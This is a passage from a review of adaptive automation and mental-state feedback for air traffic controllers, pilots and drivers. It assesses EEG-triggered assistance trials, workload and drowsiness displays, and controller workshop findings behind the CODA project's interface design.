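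Safety did not improve. In the baseline run, the traffic was free of separation losses 89% of the time when vigilance was low and 97% when it was high. In the adaptive run, the figures were 91% and 82%. The overall difference favoured the baseline and was borderline significant (p = 0.050). Berberian and colleagues suggest disregarding this result, because some controllers thought the simulator was ignoring their commands and may have stopped giving them. Each run also had only one planned separation loss.

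Another possible explanation is that a controller who has just received traffic to manage by hand has more opportunities to make mistakes than one who is watching reliable software. Returning tasks would then make controllers more alert but also cause some errors, which is worthwhile only if the automation fails often enough, or badly enough, for the alertness to matter. Each run had only one planned conflict, so the trials could hardly measure whether the added alertness outweighed the errors.

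The vigilance results are still evidence against using CODA's published rule for a tired controller in a quiet sector. The rule adds assistance when vigilance is poor, whereas MINIMA removed assistance and vigilance improved.

### Better timing or just more help?

Both trials compared adaptation with a fixed arrangement, so neither can separate the value of the EEG signal from the value of the changes it triggered. In the trial by Aricò and colleagues, heavy traffic always came in the last five minutes, so a clock could have switched the support on at the right moment. A tidier screen might also have helped just as much if it had been there from the start. In MINIMA, a timer could have assigned the controllers some traffic every ten minutes.

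Different comparisons would answer different questions:

| Compared with | What a benefit from state-triggered help would mean |
|---|---|
| No help | The help is useful, whatever the reason |
| The same help all the time | It is useful to withhold help when the operator doesn't need it |
| The same amount of help at random times | The timing matters |
| The same help triggered by traffic or task load | The state estimate adds something to what the system already knows |
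| The same help at the operator's request | The system judges the need for help better than the operator does |

The random comparison only works if both groups receive equal amounts of help. Experimenters can ensure this by recording when one participant's brain signals switched the help on and off, then replaying that schedule to another participant. If both do equally well, timing the help by the participant's own brain signals did not improve performance.

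Early laboratory work came closer to making these comparisons than the air traffic trials did. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had people fly simulated drone missions while a neural network monitored their physiological signals for high workload. Their 2007 experiment included comparison conditions with help at random times and with no help. Zhou and Liao report that, in research of this kind, help timed by physiological workload improved targeting performance significantly compared with both alternatives. This suggests that timing mattered, but when the experimenter controls the task's difficulty, a trigger based on difficulty alone might have worked equally well.

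The best air traffic evidence comparing adaptive with constant help comes from a study that used no physiological trigger. As Kaber and colleagues describe it, Hilburn and others (1997) gave experienced controllers a tool that projected conflicts between arriving aircraft and suggested solutions. The tool was always off, always on, or on only in heavy traffic, and mental workload rose least in the third condition. Holding help back can therefore be better than always providing it, and in this study a measure of traffic was enough to decide when.

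Researchers have also compared physiological triggering with manual activation of the same aids, in a simulation where one person controlled several drones. People did slightly better in the first session when they switched the aids on themselves, but by the third session they did best with physiological triggering. People apparently need time to learn how such a system behaves, so trials with a single short test, like those of Aricò and colleagues and MINIMA, may underestimate how much it can help. Operators' need to learn when to expect help also weakens the idea that silent help demands nothing from them.

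### Imposed help and approved help

In a US Army experiment reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators performed four cockpit-like tasks at once: tracking a target, watching warning lights, answering radio messages and managing fuel. The software calculated workload from the known demands of the tasks instead of measuring the person, which ruled out sensor error. When workload crossed an upper limit, the software either suggested automating a particular task or automated it without asking. When workload was too low, it either suggested handing tasks back to the pilot or handed them back without asking. Pilots could not reverse the imposed changes, so this arrangement was harsher than CODA's, which allowed a veto over takeovers.

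Half of the sessions included a panel that displayed the workload calculation. The sessions without it are closest to silent adaptation:

| Measure, without the workload panel | Software imposed the change | Pilot decided |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Awareness of immediate details (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 |
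| Score on the radio task (0–100) | 47.7 | 61.7 |

Pilots did not rate their workload lower when the system imposed help, even though this spared them a decision. Imposing help and letting pilots decide did not differ significantly across the full set of workload measures. Pilots who made the decision themselves understood the situation better, although they were somewhat worse at recalling immediate details such as the state of the warning lights. When help was imposed, pilots spent more time watching the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this extra monitoring as lower trust, and they recommend that the system ask for the pilot's consent by default and take over without it only in emergencies.

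Two of these differences probably make imposed help look worse than it is. The questions about understanding included which tasks had recently been automated, and that is easier to answer for people who switch the automation on and off themselves. The automation was also set to score about 80% on each task except tracking, well above the pilots' average on the radio task, so pilots who could choose may have handed the radio over more often. The findings still count against silent takeovers of whole tasks, because the trigger used perfect information about the task demands, yet the expected relief did not appear in the ratings. They have less bearing on small changes to a display.

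### The cost of each switch

Switching a task between manual and automatic control may offset some of the workload reduction from automation. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) ran three experiments with 40 participants each, using a NASA multitasking simulation. He found, using both objective and subjective measures, that workload stayed raised for a while after a switch. Rowan argues that system designers and models of human performance should account for this added workload.

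It sets a minimum useful duration for help. Suppose help saves s seconds of attention per minute and lasts for d minutes, and that switching it on and off costs c₁ and c₂ seconds. The net saving is:

s × d − (c₁ + c₂)

If help saves the operator 10 seconds per minute, and switching it on and off loses 15 seconds each time, it has to last more than three minutes to save time overall. These numbers are invented, but the time lost in switching is a reason for long dwell times, in addition to the annoyance of frequent mode changes. Shorter periods of help could be worthwhile if switching took less time, as it presumably does when a screen drops a few irrelevant aircraft and the operator's tasks stay the same.

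The extra effort of switching also causes a problem for systems that use workload as their trigger. If workload rises just after a task returns to the operator, the system may respond by taking the task away again, and the operator would have to adjust to a second switch because of the first. A designer could prevent this by having the system ignore the estimate for a short time after each change, but it would then miss a real overload during that time.

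### Triggers that need no physiology

Some researchers think the operator's mental state is the wrong thing to respond to. Zhou and Liao argue that lower workload is not a good goal in itself, because it can come with less awareness. For instance, drivers report less effort with adaptive cruise control, but they may also become less vigilant. A system that responds to performance would aim directly at what matters. They cite an experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) in which operators supervised uncrewed vehicles and had to notice changes on a display. Automatic target recognition came on when operators missed too many changes. Their workload was lower than when target recognition was always off or always on.

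IJtsma, Borst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology applied the idea to controllers' decisions in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (2017). They started from evidence that controllers create some of their own workload. In an earlier simulator study, participants had introduced at least one additional conflict in 120 of 400 runs. The software therefore counted the pairs of aircraft on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes, and classed a command as a bad decision if it increased that number.

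Support came on after one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the condition, and stayed on for 30 seconds. While it was on, the software proposed heading changes to resolve conflicts. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal before the software carried it out. Eighteen students and staff members with some experience of air traffic control simulations tried all three settings and fully manual control.

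The strictest setting, which gave support after a single bad decision, worked best for safety. The median run had no short-term conflict alerts, compared with two in every other condition. Participants also had fewer conflicts and needed fewer heading changes than under manual control. But workload did not fall significantly on either of two rating scales. Participants gave fewer commands of their own but had to accept or reject proposals, so the total number of actions stayed about the same.

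Frustration accounted for a larger share of the workload under the stricter settings. Participants sometimes planned two or three steps ahead, and the software, which had no information about the plan, proposed actions that interfered with it. Participants then worked against the automation, occasionally when its solution was better than theirs. Neither detecting a bad move nor estimating workload reveals what someone intends to do next.

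The Delft results also have the same weakness as the EEG trials. The strictest setting provided the most help, and IJtsma and colleagues did not include a condition in which people received proposals throughout or at random times. The improvement may therefore have come from how much help people received rather than from what triggered it. The trigger also works only after a mistake, which is tolerable when a conflict is still minutes away but less so when it is close. CODA could not use this trigger under its current limits, because its assistant is not allowed to detect conflicts and so could not tell whether a command had created one.

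The kind of support probably matters as much as its trigger. Kaber and colleagues tested adaptive automation with university students on a simulated air traffic task, applying it separately to gathering information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying out actions. The students adapted better when the automation helped with gathering information or carrying out actions than with analysis or decisions. This fits the pattern in the air traffic trials, where the EEG system that tidied the radar screen made students faster, while the Delft system that proposed decisions caused arguments. CODA's routine tasks, such as changing a transponder code, mostly involve carrying out actions, so help given without showing the estimate is more likely to work there.

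Performance triggers stop working when the operator has little to do. Zhou and Liao faced this problem with construction inspectors, who look for hazards without producing a continuous record of their performance. They therefore proposed inferring performance from EEG, and tested the idea on 70 construction workers judging photographs of building sites. A controller who supervises reliable automation is in a similar position, because there are few commands to judge and a traffic count does not show whether the controller is still paying attention. A state estimate can add the most here, and much less in a busy sector, where traffic and task load already indicate that the controller needs help.

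## What happens when people are shown their own state?

A system can show operators an estimate of their mental state and let them decide what to do, instead of changing the work for them. Operators often have information that the software lacks, such as their plans for the next two or three steps, which the Delft software kept disrupting. But a display is useful only if it adds to what people already know about their own state or makes that knowledge easier to act on.

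Displaying pilots' workload might help for two reasons. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing* that pilots may not admit they are overloaded because of company culture, rank or personality. They may also fail to notice that a colleague is struggling, because a busy pilot has no attention to spare for watching someone else. Some airlines have pilots report their workload aloud with phrases such as "I'm red – how about you?", according to *The Crew Workload Manager*, an earlier paper by Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues on the same design. This only works if the pilot is willing to say it. The researchers proposed an instrument as an "honest broker", reasoning that a pilot would take a reading better than a colleague's hint that they can't cope.

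### A workload display for two pilots

The Crew Workload Manager shows both pilots' workload on a screen between their seats. Each pilot's workload appears as a band on that pilot's side of a vertical line, and a wider band means a higher workload. The bands cover the last five minutes, with the newest reading at the top, so a pilot can tell a brief spike from a prolonged rise. Labels above the bands show whether each pilot's current workload is low, medium or high.

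A text message also appears among the aircraft's other alerts, but only when one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low. In other combinations, passing a task from one pilot to the other might take more effort than it saves. The earlier design had a second message for when both pilots were overloaded, a problem they cannot solve by sharing tasks. In both versions, the system reports workload and the pilots choose what to change, which is the job of the decision logic in Feigh and colleagues' loop.

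Dorneich and colleagues tested the display in an Airbus A320 simulator with six men, only one of whom had a pilot's licence. Each worked with a partner who, unknown to him, was a member of the research team. The pair shared five simple tasks that imitated cockpit work: responding to warning lights, tracking a target, correcting engine dials, balancing fuel and answering radio calls. Only the radio task could be passed from one partner to the other.

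A script changed the pace of the work every minute, in small steps so that participants would not notice the change. Each 15-minute trial contained five two-minute periods of unbalanced workload. In four of them, the partner waited 60 seconds before offering or asking for help. In the fifth, he spoke up at once to avoid making the participant suspicious, and the researchers left this period out of the results. Every participant completed two trials without the display and then two with it.

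| Average per trial | Display off | Display on | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of balance, partner starts with the radio | 189.7 s | 124.7 s | 0.004 (both arrangements together) |
| Time out of balance, participant starts with the radio | 212.2 s | 161.2 s | as above |
| Correct requests to share the task | 2.17 | 3.67 | 0.007 |
| Unnecessary requests | 0.92 | 1.33 | 0.21 |

The display cut the time spent out of balance by about a third in one arrangement and a quarter in the other. Averaged over the four periods that counted, an imbalance lasted about 50 seconds without the display and 36 seconds with it. The partner stepped in after 60 seconds, which is close to the 50-second average, so participants without the display often did not act before he did. His help probably made the display's benefit look smaller, because some imbalances without the display would have lasted longer if he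 had not stepped in.

Dorneich and colleagues found no significant change in performance on any of the five tasks. The trial had six participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance. It was also unlikely to show an improvement, because they had deliberately kept the highest workload below the level at which performance would suffer. At one point in their discussion, they call the rise in unnecessary requests significant, but their own test does not support this.

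The fixed order is a bigger weakness, because some of the improvement could have come from practice. Participants trained for at least an hour, twice what earlier tests had suggested they needed to master the tasks. But they may still have been learning to notice a partner's overload, and each had already done half an hour of trials before the display came on.

Participants' comments fit the "honest broker" idea. All six said the display made it easier to judge their partner's workload, and one felt he could share tasks "without uncertainty that I may disturb or cause some trouble". They ignored the text messages because the bands showed the same information.

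### What a perfect signal leaves out

The software set the bands from the pace of each person's tasks, not from a measurement of their mental state. It used combinations that the researchers had already tested for low, medium and high workload. This isolated the effect of the display, because if sensors had supplied the readings and participants had done no better, the cause could have been either the display or the sensors. The researchers also knew exactly when each imbalance began, so they could time the response to it.

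The drawback is that participants hardly ever saw a wrong reading. On rare occasions the display showed high workload when they felt it was medium, and they said they trusted the display. Dorneich and colleagues report accuracy above 90% in earlier work with brain and heart signals, but a display for two people is correct only when both readings are. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so at least one band would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

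The experiment is also better evidence about showing task load than about showing mental state. The same bands could have been displayed without anyone wearing a sensor, and an air traffic assistant that already counts aircraft and pending coordination could draw something similar. We also can't tell how much participants gained from seeing their own workload. The display seemed to help whichever partner was overloaded, but the comments were mostly about the other person's band, and letting colleagues see each other's state raises separate questions.

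### A lamp that turns red

*Workload Alerts* (Maior, Wilson and Sharples, 2018) tested a display that showed each person their own workload, measured with a real sensor. Its 32 participants, whose average age was about 25, played Airport Madness 4, a commercial game in which the player directs landings and takeoffs while traffic builds. A headband shone near-infrared light into the player's forehead to detect changes in blood oxygen, which indicate brain activity. When the signal rose far enough above its average for the previous 30 seconds, desk lamps around the player turned from white to red, then back to white when workload fell.

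The researchers compared the lamps with self-rating, a method that air traffic simulations often use to track workload. Every 30 seconds a sound prompted players to rate their workload from 1 to 5 on a mobile device. Each person played for seven minutes with the lamps, with self-rating, with both and with neither, in varying order.

Partway through the study, several players complained that the red light was stressful. After the first 15 players, the researchers swapped the colours, so for the other 17 the lamps were red at low workload and turned white at high workload.

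Across all 32 players, performance did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The two groups gave different results:

| | First group (red = high workload) | Second group (white = high workload) |
|---|---|---|
| Average landings with neither lamps nor self-rating | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Average landings with both | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Effect of self-rating on landings | Fewer landings (p = 0.035) | Not significant (p = 0.92) |
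| Effect of lamps on landings | Not significant (p = 0.31) | Not significant (p = 0.73) |

Maior and colleagues conclude that self-rating interferes with the work and that the lamps do not. The claim about self-rating is plausible, but earlier studies had conflicting results, and the evidence for it here comes only from the first group. In the second group, players did worst with neither lamps nor ratings, which is hard to reconcile with ratings being a burden. The claim about the lamps rests only on a failure to find harm in a small sample.

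However, self-rating has a problem that doesn't depend on the landing counts. Players missed prompts when they were busiest, and some were surprised to learn afterwards that they had missed any. One said that answering "takes you out of the action" and that it took a while to get back into it. A system that relies on operators to report overload will therefore tend not to get those reports when operators are busiest.

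Players responded to the lamps in very different ways. One took red as a cue to search the screen for small aircraft they might have missed. Others paused or took a deep breath. Another tried to relax to turn the lamps white, and ended up watching the lamps as well as the planes. One player asked why the system showed him red if he already knew he was busy, although he also described himself as "really bad at judging my own workload". In the second group, where red meant low workload, one player thought red meant they weren't working hard enough.

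The last reaction is worrying because a player with spare capacity had done nothing wrong, but the colour made a neutral reading look like criticism. Eleven of the 15 players in the first group said the lamps had affected them, compared with six of the 17 in the second, so the same information had a different effect depending on which state was red.

Maior and colleagues did not observe players responding to the lamps by using the game's ways to reduce load, such as sending an aircraft around again or reserving one runway for landings. They had not designed the study to detect such changes, so this isn't strong evidence that none occurred. Still, the contrast with the cockpit experiment is suggestive, since participants there had one obvious remedy and the screen made it clear when to use it. *Information, assessment, or decision* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds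 of feedback on speed and following distance in a driving simulator: plain information, an assessment of that information, and a decision based on the assessment. The effects were limited overall, but decision feedback improved driving. Showing operators only a reading of their workload is closer to giving them plain information.

### Drivers who can see their drowsiness

Driving research has compared visible and hidden state readings more directly. In *Biobehavioral Responses to Drowsy Driving Alarms and Alerting Stimuli*, a study for the US road safety agency by Mallis, Maislin and colleagues (2000), 16 commercial truck drivers each completed two four-hour simulator drives straight after a normal night's work. A camera tracked how much of the time their eyelids covered their pupils, a sign of drowsiness.

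On one drive, a gauge with green, yellow and red lights showed the reading, and a tone sounded when the driver became drowsy. If the drowsiness lasted, the driver got either a spoken warning or a buzzer with a burst of peppermint scent. On the other drive, the system gave no feedback but made the same calculations, so the researchers could count the alarms it would have given. Half of the drivers did the drive with feedback first.

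Feedback helped mainly on the return leg, when drivers were sleepier. On that leg they triggered fewer alarms and drifted out of their lane less often than when feedback was hidden. Both benefits were significantly larger on the return leg than on the way out (p = 0.040 and p = 0.036), but neither was significant when averaged over the whole drive. The drowsiest drivers benefited most. Of the seven with more than 40 alarms over the two drives, five had fewer with feedback, compared with three of the other nine.

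Drivers also stretched and rubbed their faces and necks more when the feedback was on. These movements did not cluster around the times when the gauge showed drowsiness. Knowing they were being monitored may have affected the drivers as much as what the gauge showed. If so, a poor sensor might have produced some of the same benefit.

No driver stopped to rest, with or without feedback. They had little reason to stop in the experiment, because they earned money for finishing on time and could not nap or have caffeine. They kept themselves awake by moving about, which helps only briefly.

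The most troubling result came from a ten-minute reaction test after the drive. Before the test, drivers rated themselves less sleepy when they had just driven with feedback than when it was hidden. They had just as many lapses during the test, and afterwards the difference in how sleepy they felt was gone. The feedback seems to have made them feel more alert than they were. A driver in that position might decide to keep going, and a controller might decline a break.

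Real-time feedback on ordinary roads has had a small effect in the same direction. In *Real-time driver drowsiness feedback improves driver alertness and self-reported driving performance* (2015), 15 Army Reserve members drove as usual for four to eight weeks and could see a drowsiness score for about half of that time. They were slightly less drowsy in the 419 drives with the score than in the 385 without it, and they rated their own alertness and driving higher. Peaks of drowsiness were also fewer and shorter, which suggests that drivers were responding to the score itself. But the researchers did not test whether signals at random moments would have kept people awake just as well.

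People's more valuable response to seeing their own state may come after work. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, a review of eyelid-based systems, describes a trial in which truck drivers on real roads received feedback on their drowsiness, reactions and lane keeping. Their night driving improved, and they also slept longer on their days off. Sleeping more treats the cause of drowsiness, unlike a momentary response such as rubbing one's neck.

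These results apply better to fatigue on a quiet night shift than to overload. A drowsy driver can respond to the reading, for example by sitting up straight, without neglecting the road, at least for a few minutes. An overloaded controller needs less work, and can't reduce the workload with that kind of response.

### Distraction, worry and false readings

Any display takes some attention. In *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, people doing a laboratory task responded more slowly when they were shown visual feedback linked to their performance. The feedback concerned performance rather than mental state, and people may also have slowed down to be careful. Still, the result shows that even information meant to help can slow people down, which fits the warnings from CODA's controllers against too much detail. The workload bands and the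 lamps caused no measurable loss, perhaps because people could ignore them, whereas self-rating required an answer.

Worry could do more damage than distraction because, if a high stress reading makes an operator anxious, the anxiety could raise the next reading. Some of Maior and colleagues' players said that high readings made them anxious, but their performance didn't fall measurably. Researchers can test whether people are affected by the information or just by a changing light or sound by replacing the true signal with a false one.

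*Neurofeedback Gets You Back In the Zone*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment that gave people feedback on their arousal, the body's general level of activation. Participants flew a demanding simulated course until they failed. On each attempt they heard true feedback, sham feedback or silence, chosen at random. The true feedback was a slow artificial heartbeat that grew louder as their arousal, estimated from EEG, increased. With it, participants lasted about 20% longer and got about 20% farther, and their pupils and heart rhythm indicated that they were calmer.

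Learning that you are tense therefore doesn't have to make you more tense, and it may even help if calming down is the right response. On this course, too much arousal was a cause of failure, so calming down addressed the problem directly. But calming down doesn't reduce the workload of a controller who is tense because 18 aircraft are on the frequency. Controllers also need their hearing for the radio, and they can't start again after a failed attempt. The experiment is good evidence that accurate feedback can help people regulate themselves, but weak evidence that it would help controllers control traffic.

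Another sham experiment offers evidence on whether people would notice a wrong reading. In *Neurofeedback Using Real-Time Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Enhances Motor Imagery Related Cortical Activation*, 21 people imagined making a movement while a bar showed either their real brain activity or a sham signal. Each person received both, and most could not tell in which order. On average, the participants rated their mental imagery at 5.0 with real feedback and 4.1 with the sham (p < 0.05). The real bars were also higher on average, so some people may have rated themselves better because they saw a higher bar. But the link between bar height and self-rating was weak and not significant, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out.

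People have no everyday sense of what their brain does when they imagine a movement, so they easily accept a false signal about it. An air traffic controller with only two aircraft on the screen would probably question a reading of overload. People find it harder to judge their own fatigue or poor vigilance, and a controller might well accept a wrong reading of either. A display of mental state is most useful where people judge themselves badly, but that is also where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

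The direction of the error also matters. A display that wrongly shows fatigue may worry the operator or prompt an unnecessary break, while one that wrongly shows alertness may lead a tired operator to carry on. The finding that truck drivers felt less sleepy after accurate feedback suggests that false reassurance is a realistic risk, although nobody in that experiment received a false reading.

Some of these risks disappear if people see their readings outside working hours. One of Maior and colleagues' players said they would prefer to look at a record afterwards. In *Psychophysiological and Dual-Task Effects of Biofeedback and Neurofeedback Interventions in Airforce Pilots*, six Spanish fighter pilot trainees practised regulating their heart and brain signals over 24 sessions, while six others served as controls. The trained group later showed heart rhythms typical of a calmer state during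 alarm sounds, mental arithmetic and real flights, and did better at the arithmetic. With six people in each group, this is only a first indication that pilots can benefit without having to watch a display in the air.

### Effects shown and effects feared

The experiments support two benefits of live displays. People share tasks sooner when a reliable display shows them an imbalance, although the evidence comes from six men who were not professional pilots. Drivers become somewhat less drowsy when they can see their drowsiness, and the evidence for this is stronger because the effect appeared in commercial drivers and on real roads. There is no good evidence yet that a live workload reading improves the performance of an overloaded person working alone.

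The harms researchers have measured include slower responses to feedback in the laboratory and a false sense of alertness after a drive. It is well documented that people complain of stress from a red light, but not that this stress makes their work worse. These experiments have not tested the most serious fear, that operators will believe a wrong reading and make a dangerous decision because of it. Replaying one person's signals to another, which can test the timing of help, could also test this. Each controller would see their own reading in one session, another controller's in the next, and none in a third. If they did worse with another controller's reading than with none, designers would know how much harm a wrong reading can do.

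## What state information do controllers want to see?

In these experiments, researchers chose what to show the drivers, pilots and game players. CODA's designers instead asked controllers what they would want on the screen. The controllers wanted a plain alert when their condition became a safety concern, and more detail only if they looked for it.

### Whom CODA consulted

CODA's requirements for displaying mental state come from two sets of consultations. In one, Marsman and colleagues at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR drafted guidelines based on findings from air traffic control and other fields, such as the car industry. They then interviewed three former controllers, all men, about the draft in a session at a European air traffic service provider. The men did not want a flood of notifications whenever CODA acted, because controllers have to keep a mental picture of the traffic. They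 also thought the system should take the controller's mental state into account when it sends a notification.

The other consultation was a series of three workshops at ENAC in Toulouse, which Veyrié and colleagues describe:

| Workshop | Participants | Researchers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023, 3 hours | 4 expert en-route controllers, 3 student controllers | 3 | Which routine tasks an assistant might support, and which it must leave alone |
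| 24 July 2024, 2 hours | 2 expert controllers, 2 engineering students specialising in data visualisation | 3 | The first prototype screens |
| 2–3 October 2024, 2 hours | 2 expert controllers | 4 | The final prototype, including its display of mental state |

The workshops involved eight different experts, all of whom taught at ENAC and had more than 15 years' experience. The first workshop produced no reported findings on displaying mental state. In the second, participants discussed how the system would infer fatigue or workload, and whether controllers should see the result. The two experts in the third workshop provided an answer.

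### One word, with the rest on request

The controllers in the third workshop preferred essential alerts to a continuous display. The researchers' notes include the remark "only needed 'FATIGUE'". The controllers warned that too much detail could distract them, but they accepted a fuller display "if I can access it when I want".

Veyrié and colleagues turned these remarks into a layered design. The automation mode and the owner of each task stay visible all the time, because controllers need them to work with the assistant. The controller's mental state appears only in the other two layers:

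| Layer | What it shows | When it appears | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The current mode, and whether the controller or CODA has each task | Always | In or near the radar display, flight strips or task timeline |
| Alert | A short warning about the controller's state | When the estimate crosses a threshold | Not settled |
| Detail | How the system measured the state, and how confident it is | When the controller opens it | Outside the main traffic display |

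The detail can stay outside the traffic display without a separate device. Veyrié and colleagues suggest an adjacent panel or a layer that the controller can open, so that the detail never covers the traffic. CODA's prototype did run on its own screen, but CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains that the team kept it apart from the simulator because extracting live data made the simulator unstable.

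Where to put the alert is a harder choice. It would compete with the aircraft labels on the radar screen, but a controller concentrating on a conflict might miss it at the edge of the workstation. Marsman and colleagues note in their guidelines that people can overlook changes on a screen, especially when their attention has narrowed, and recommend that CODA choose between visual, auditory and other alerts according to the controller's mental load.

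Veyrié and colleagues also want to avoid frequent small updates, which could draw controllers into unhelpful self-monitoring. That happened to the player in Maior and colleagues' experiment who ended up watching the lamps as well as the planes. Unlike the drowsiness gauge for truck drivers, an alert-only display has no green light, so it might also avoid some of the false reassurance that the gauge seemed to give.

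Controllers may take the absence of an alert as a sign that they are fine, but it could also mean that the estimate is too uncertain to trigger one or that a sensor has come loose. The detail panel should therefore distinguish "no sign of fatigue" from "no usable reading". The system should still announce the failure, because a controller who doesn't know about it has no reason to look at the panel.

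### How much two controllers can tell us

The preference for a one-word alert comes from a workshop with two experts. Even if 40% of controllers preferred a continuous display, two picked at random would both prefer alerts 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so agreement between two people is weak evidence of what controllers in general prefer.

Both controllers taught at the school whose researchers were designing the interface. The research team also ran the sessions, took the notes and sorted the comments into themes. The researchers tried to limit their influence by asking neutral questions and proposing no solutions, but they acknowledge that the two controllers may have been more familiar with advanced automation, or more open to it, than other European controllers.

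The team would also change the design in response to a single expert's comment if it revealed a safety problem, such as confusion over who owned a task. This is a sensible way to develop a prototype, but it means a published requirement may represent one person's opinion.

How much state information controllers want may also depend on their experience. CODA's *Functional requirements document (FRD)* (2024) summarises the conclusions of five earlier European projects on AI in air traffic management. The projects found that experienced controllers want fewer explanations during live work, while novices and trainees look further into the reasons for a proposal. Those conclusions concern explanations of the AI's advice, but newer controllers might also want to know more about a fatigue reading. CODA's three student controllers attended only the first workshop, so no trainee commented on the final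 display.

The experts also judged a prototype in a meeting, which is different from receiving a fatigue alert at the end of a night shift. People may not use a display the way their requests suggest. In Dorneich and colleagues' cockpit experiment, participants ignored the text alerts and relied on the continuous bands. The bands let them compare their workload with a partner's, which may be why a continuous display suited them. A controller who sees only their own state has less to gain from watching it all the time.

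Still, the controllers' preference is a reasonable starting point. Nobody has good evidence that a live workload reading helps an overloaded person working alone, so leaving it off the main screen probably loses little. A simulator trial could compare an alert alone, an alert with optional detail, and a permanent display, all with the same automation. Researchers could record how often controllers open the detail, where they look, and whether they miss anything in the traffic.

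### Is the triangle always on, or on demand?

Marsman and colleagues' guidelines can be read as allowing a state display that opens on request, which is compatible with what the workshop controllers wanted. They recommend that an air traffic controller's (ATCO's) estimated state "should always be accessible to the ATCO with minimal effort". A button that opens the state reading would make it accessible without keeping it on screen. The guidelines use stronger wording for the automation mode, which should be both directly accessible and "clearly visible".

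They also recommend that the displayed state change slowly, to limit distraction. CODA's platform rated workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high. It calculated its forecasts of these states over a five-minute window that moved forward every minute, so each window shared four minutes with the one before.

Such a window smooths the reading, but the label can still change after a single busy minute. As an invented example, suppose the software takes one workload score per minute, averages the last five, and labels any average above 62 as high. If the score holds at 60 for five minutes and then jumps to 75 for one minute, the average rises to 63 and the label changes to high. Even if the score then returns to 60, the label stays high for five minutes, until the busy minute drops out of the window. A display therefore needs hysteresis or a dwell time even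 when the underlying reading is smooth.

The platform also recalculated its forecast whenever the controller handed a flight to the assistant, so a permanent display could change just after the controller clicked. The change would show the controller what the handover was expected to achieve, but would also add movement to the screen while they were working.

CODA's final interface has a permanent display of this kind, a small triangle at the top edge of the controller's view that summarises traffic, task load and mental state (labelled "Neuro"). Grey marks the current situation and blue the predicted one. Veyrié and colleagues intended the triangle to show at a glance which of the three is causing a change in the automation.

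There is a good case for the triangle. Glancing at it takes less effort than opening a panel, and it explains both the automation and the controller's state. If it left out mental state, controllers could draw the wrong conclusion when the state estimate had tipped the decision. But the triangle also keeps the controller's own condition permanently in view. This conflicts with the requirement Veyrié and colleagues drew from the third workshop, to keep mental-state information separate from the main display and mostly available on demand.

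The order of the work probably explains the conflict. The team developed a compact display of the system's inputs between the second and third workshops, then showed the final prototype to the two experts. The experts' request for less detail was therefore partly a reaction to an existing display, and the published interface doesn't fully reflect that request. Bonelli reports that controllers in the 2025 simulator trial could check their present and predicted mental state through an interface with a basic and a detailed view. The interface was rated "relatively supportive" as a whole, with room for improvement, so it is unclear whether the triangle helped.

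A better compromise would be to keep traffic and task load visible and show mental state only when it crosses the alert threshold or the controller opens the detail. When mental state is hidden, two small bars could replace the triangle.

Even then, controllers could sometimes work out the software's estimate of their state from the automation mode, which is always visible. In the earlier example with building traffic, the traffic score was 2.4 and the task-load score was 2.0, both below the 2.6 needed for Proactive-Strong. Only the mental-state score could have triggered that mode. A controller who knew the rule and saw "Proactive-Strong" in a moderately busy sector could infer that the software had rated them as strained. Making the estimate easy to open is better than leaving controllers to guess it.

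### What a short label leaves out

"FATIGUE" gives little detail, but it identifies the problem. The triangle's "Neuro" corner shows how much support the controller seems to need, but not why. The mental-state index reduces the 54 possible combinations of the platform's four ratings (3 × 3 × 3 × 2) to three levels, so a tired controller and an overloaded one could be assigned the same level.

The traffic corner can help explain a high state rating, which is unlikely to mean overload in a quiet sector. In a busy sector, however, a high rating could mean overload, fatigue or both, so an alert should name the state it refers to, as the controllers' example did.

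Their example also concerned only fatigue, and they may not accept "STRESS" in the same way. Some stress can be helpful, so an alert based only on a high stress reading could interrupt someone who is working well and suggest that something is wrong. A stress reading is better left in the detail panel until a system can reliably tell effective stress from ineffective stress.

A one-word alert also makes an uncertain estimate look certain. Suppose the software gives a 40% probability that fatigue is high, 35% that it is medium and 25% that it is low. "High" is the most likely label, but it has a 60% chance of being wrong. The alert "FATIGUE" would look the same if the probability of high fatigue were 95%.

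Putting the confidence figure in the detail panel helps only if the controller opens the panel, and a busy controller may not. The designer could use a more cautious label, such as "POSSIBLE FATIGUE", but controllers would then have to decide how seriously to take it. A simpler solution is to withhold the alert until confidence is high enough for the controller to trust the label as written. This minimum confidence should be set separately from the one that lets the assistant act, because a needless alert and a needless takeover have different consequences.

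The triangle has the same problem with forecasts. Blue distinguishes a prediction from a current reading but doesn't show how good the prediction is. The same corner combines forecasts of workload and fatigue with weaker forecasts of stress and vigilance. Veyrié and colleagues describe no marking for an uncertain or missing state estimate. The triangle could use a dashed outline for an uncertain estimate and leave the corner empty when the estimate is missing.

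### Requirements for other aviation assistants

Designers of other aviation assistants have proposed layering similar to CODA's. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) sets out 165 requirements for HAIKU, a European project developing assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. Under these requirements, an assistant should give uncertainty estimates on request and explain itself at several levels of detail. Ernst and colleagues describe a similar layering for a pilot's mission-planning display. Pilots should be able to spot a problem quickly while doing other work, then compare the proposed plans, and analyse them more closely only if they have time.

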